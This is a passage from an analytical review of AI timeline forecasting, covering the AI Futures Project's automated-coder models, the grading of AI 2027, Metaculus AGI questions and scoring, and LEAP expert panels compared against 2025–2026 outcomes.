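The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, has a newer model that still uses effective compute but drops the comparisons to brains and evolution. It first forecasts when an "automated coder" will exist, a narrower milestone than transformative AI. This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model then estimates how quickly AI research would speed up after that point.

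The group originally predicted this milestone from measurements by METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The model extrapolates the time horizon until it reaches a level that might be enough for an automated coder.

METR's time horizon measures what a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon length concerns how much experience training needs before it yields useful feedback. If skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer tasks, as Cotra suggested they might, a system trained on feedback every few seconds could still have a METR time horizon of days. METR's finding that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's anchor based on seconds. Alexander treats the two quantities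 as nearly the same when he writes that it does.

The table gives each forecaster's median date for an automated coder, with the range from 10% to 90% probability where available.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

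*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The second change was a judgment about one model, and METR's data don't determine what time horizon an automated coder would need.

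In August, the group acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how far the trend will bend upward, so their dates differ greatly. In Dafoe's terms, the time horizon's accuracy as an indicator is unclear.

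They now put the most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives. With these estimates, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The full model, which also includes the effect of AI on its own development, gives an earlier date.

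This method's endpoint is clearer, but its starting value is uncertain. A survey of employees at the AI company Anthropic found an average uplift of 4, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its own estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, starting from 4 gives a date of September 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030.

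A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three independent forecasts, because the same person chose all the inputs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing numbers. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's output before choosing his. He thinks a shortage of suitable training data, which the model doesn't represent separately, would probably delay the milestone a little. Another stated doubt is that effective compute, a single figure for training computation, describes a model's abilities less and less well.

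Kwa (2026) used a similar framework with different assumptions and got a later date. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* simplified the AI Futures Model and made its assumptions deliberately conservative. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development was late 2032. The date is later partly because this milestone is stricter than an automated coder.

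### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. It contains enough dated numbers for readers to compare its pace with that of real events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by early 2026 the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

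They convert a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline, which reaches full coding automation 1.75 years after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 1.75 / 0.75 ≈ 2.3 years, until mid-2027. At 65%, it would take until the end of that year. The calculation assumes that events will keep lagging by the same proportion, but in February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would move the date to 2028 or later.

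The grade also depends on how they average. In February they averaged by category, such as compute or benchmark scores. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute. The choice of average mattered as much as the new data available by July.

Some predictions had clearly failed by August. In the scenario, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become as a public issue. The speedup of AI research software was also well behind schedule, partly because they now thought they had overestimated its 2025 level.

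### The November 2026 revision

In November METR published an investigation of Anthropic that changed these forecasts considerably. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

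Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. If nobody deliberately slows development, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

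The group based its revision on more than the model that had just failed. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress predicts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and an exponential one based on employees' reports of uplift predicts it in mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its own model that match the 1.7-fold figure, the median was February 2027. The forecasts are still sensitive to new evidence, and the date moved later again when the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

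Cotra (2026) similarly writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That is far earlier than the 2050s, though the claim is conditional and not a new median. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the findings as strong evidence that AI research will soon be fully automated and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence.

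Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the investigation concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people who forecast later dates expect the delay to come after that automation, for example because AI developers will need data from fields where it is slow to collect, and METR's findings provide no evidence on that. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic progressed faster partly because it had more computing power for experiments. If so, the speedup due to AI is smaller than 1.7-fold, and the dates for a superhuman AI researcher should move later too.

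## Metaculus and expert forecasting panels

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform open to anyone, collects forecasts from thousands of users, whereas the AI Futures Project's dates depend on numbers that a few people chose. Every Metaculus question has written resolution criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to invited experts. Both organizations can score forecasters once a question resolves, and by late 2026 enough short-range questions about AI had resolved for a first comparison.

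### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution for a question about a date. Metaculus combines each user's latest forecast into a community prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, this is the weighted median of the probabilities. For dates, it is a weighted average of the distributions, much like the averaged curves in the AI Impacts surveys.

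When a question resolves, users earn points according to the probability they gave to what happened. The simplest score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × log₂(p / 0.5),

where p is the user's probability for the actual outcome. Someone who gave an event 80% earns 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. Entering 99% would raise the gain to 99 points and the loss to 564. A user who really believes 80% can therefore expect to gain 28 points by entering that number and to lose 34 by entering 99%, so exaggeration doesn't pay.

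Metaculus also compares users with others who answered the same questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains that this is necessary because a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were as easy as whether the sun would rise. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* (Metaculus, 2024) describes a tournament for AI forecasters in which all of the roughly 300 questions resolved within three months. But Metaculus' two main AGI questions can stay open until the end of the 22nd century, so users who answer them may wait a long time to learn how well they did.

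### Two sets of tests for AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of Metaculus, wrote the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It resolves when a single system can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by exchanging text;
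- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from images and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

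*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder tests:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test, with images and audio as well as text, in which the judges try to expose the machine;
- assembling a complex model car from instructions written for people;
- an average of 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each subject;
- solving 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

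The system must be integrated enough to explain its answers or report on its progress with the car, so a bundle of separate programs doesn't qualify. The harder question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies this question.

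The table gives the community's median dates, with the middle half of the distribution in brackets where available. The 2020 entry is approximate because The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported only that the 2023 date was about 25 years earlier than the 2020 one. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* also covers the harder question in 2022 and 2023.

| When forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
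|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet open |
| 2022 | – | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

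Both dates moved up by decades before the end of 2023. The date for Aguirre's question then moved back by more than a year and a half, which is odd because AI was improving quickly. The median date of January 2026 passed without a resolution. One such miss doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates will be too early about half the time.

The tests themselves are probably much of the reason. The Loebner Prize competition was last held in 2019, so its silver prize is no longer awarded. The SAT condition made sense when researchers assembled small training sets by hand, but a model trained on much of the web has probably seen far more than ten exams. Developers also train commercial chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and a judge can identify one by asking for something its provider forbids. Laboratories have little reason to build a system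 that gets around these obstacles and also plays the 1984 video game included in the criteria.

Tests can also become too easy. Researchers designed the Winograd challenge so that a program couldn't pass by using word statistics from large collections of text. Anthony Cohn notes in a chapter for the OECD that statistical methods have still done far better on it than anyone anticipated. A company could in principle resolve the question by training one network on all four of Aguirre's tests, even if the system was good at little else.

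People can disagree about whether AGI already exists. The software designer Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4, released in 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it does at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks.

Other forecasts on the platform suggest that users don't consider the harder question definitive either. In mid-2026, Metaculus users expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI. The medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the order makes sense if building a model car is harder for AI than most intellectual work. Users also expected the world economy to be growing by about 7% a year five years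 after AGI, well short of the 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, though this median comes from just 35 people.

### The Persuasion Tournament's AI questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had better-defined near-term targets. Participants forecast AI scores on three benchmarks, covering competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and comprehension of long texts (QuALITY). They also forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's accuracy study.

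| Target | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, but both groups underestimated it. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, where the superforecasters were more accurate. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters may have generally expected slow change, which helped their accuracy on most subjects but hurt it on AI.

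The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but the combined forecasts did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

### LEAP

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with monthly surveys planned through 2028. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. For comparison, the institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who earned that title mostly by forecasting geopolitics, and about 1,400 members of the American public. The four expert groups gave much the same forecasts. About 8% of 408 comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

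In the second survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reports that the most confident quarter of experts gave at least 81%, and the least confident quarter 30% or less. The experts answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025), a year before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would mean only about 6% in the first year, which suggests the forecast was too cautious about timing.

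LEAP's AGI question dates from its eighth survey, conducted in April and May 2026 and published in June. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

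The 2050 date excludes the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the combined probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s, nearly thirty years after the Metaculus date for general AI. LEAP's definition omits the model car but requires top professional performance in every desk job, whereas Metaculus requires success on a few specific tests.

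An AGI question that resolves by a vote of the panel also mixes forecasts about AI with forecasts about the panelists. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected to an earlier question of this kind, about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

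0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

The institute had asked what share of panelists would choose each description, but reported the answers as if they were probabilities of rapid progress. It corrected the report but defended the format, because researchers can score forecasts against a vote. titotal accepts this point but would also ask people directly what they believe.

Even a forecasting question with clear rules can exclude a closely related event. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

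### Forecasts against outcomes

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey separate from LEAP in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with events up to October 2026. The table combines these sources with the institute's reports.

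| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming), end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 14%. Todd: 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5. Public: 3. Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
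| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath was an especially clear warning for LEAP. Only 23% of its experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to master the benchmark by the end of 2030, while Todd had expected a score of 97% that year.

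The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro soon after the survey closed in December 2025, already matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Three more correct answers would account for the difference. Both figures are far above the 14% forecast, but so few problems are weak evidence about programming in general.

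Revenue doesn't have this weakness. It grew about 4.8-fold at the three companies in 2025, when many AI Digest respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion annualized for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

Some forecasts held up well. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. They deserve less credit for this because GDP and employment usually change slowly, so a rule of no change would have done as well. AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and a little too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (they predicted 88%, and the result was 80.9%). They expected 2% of Americans to name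 technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Company leaders and the other groups

Todd concludes from this record that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. He estimates that people would have done pretty well by assuming that events the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

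Several of the leaders' deadlines have nonetheless passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three predictions for 2025 as misses: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI more intelligent than any single human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce. The site selects the most prominent predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts, so its overall success rate means little. Musk's prediction also fails the clairvoyance test, because there is no agreed way to compare a machine's intelligence with a person's.

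The leaders' larger predictions are still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. So far, employment has been closer to the experts' forecast.

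Todd's ranking of superforecasters below experts is less well supported than his finding that most people expected slower AI progress than occurred. The ranking fits the results on the Persuasion Tournament's AI questions, but not LEAP's spring 2026 survey, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

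The evidence for both claims covers only 18 months. Todd had also taken part in the contest he was judging, and he chose the comparisons after seeing the results. He is candid about his own record: three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated range or on course to be, and the other two were much too low. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 80% ranges will miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time, so the two misses are not strong evidence against him.

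The misses also have a common cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, so when the new one continued he was too low on several questions at once. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they provide roughly as much information about a forecaster's general bias as

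n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. For five errors with a correlation of 0.6, this comes to about 1.5. The true correlation is unknown, but results on mathematics, programming and time horizons all depend on the same few models, and revenue partly does too.

### Benchmark accuracy and AGI dates

AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference. Benchmark results don't settle the larger disagreement, and one reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that people can expect the same scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree in this way.

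A benchmark result can be very surprising and still barely help anyone choose between two theories, if it was almost equally likely under both. Suppose someone is evenly divided between a theory with AGI by 2030 and one with AGI after 2050. If a result had a 40% chance under the early theory and a 30% chance under the late one, seeing it raises the early theory's probability only from 50% to 57%.

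LEAP's panelists seem to treat benchmarks similarly. The median expert expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but expects AGI to take another twenty years. After nine months in which AI beat many of their forecasts, the experts' average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture.

Forecasting skill may not carry over to such distant questions either. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional short-range questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) considers it an open problem how far this success extends to other kinds of question.

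More demanding tests could be more informative. In a study reported by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters considered which results would change their minds about a three-fold acceleration in AI progress. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median probability of such an acceleration would be higher, but still only 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.
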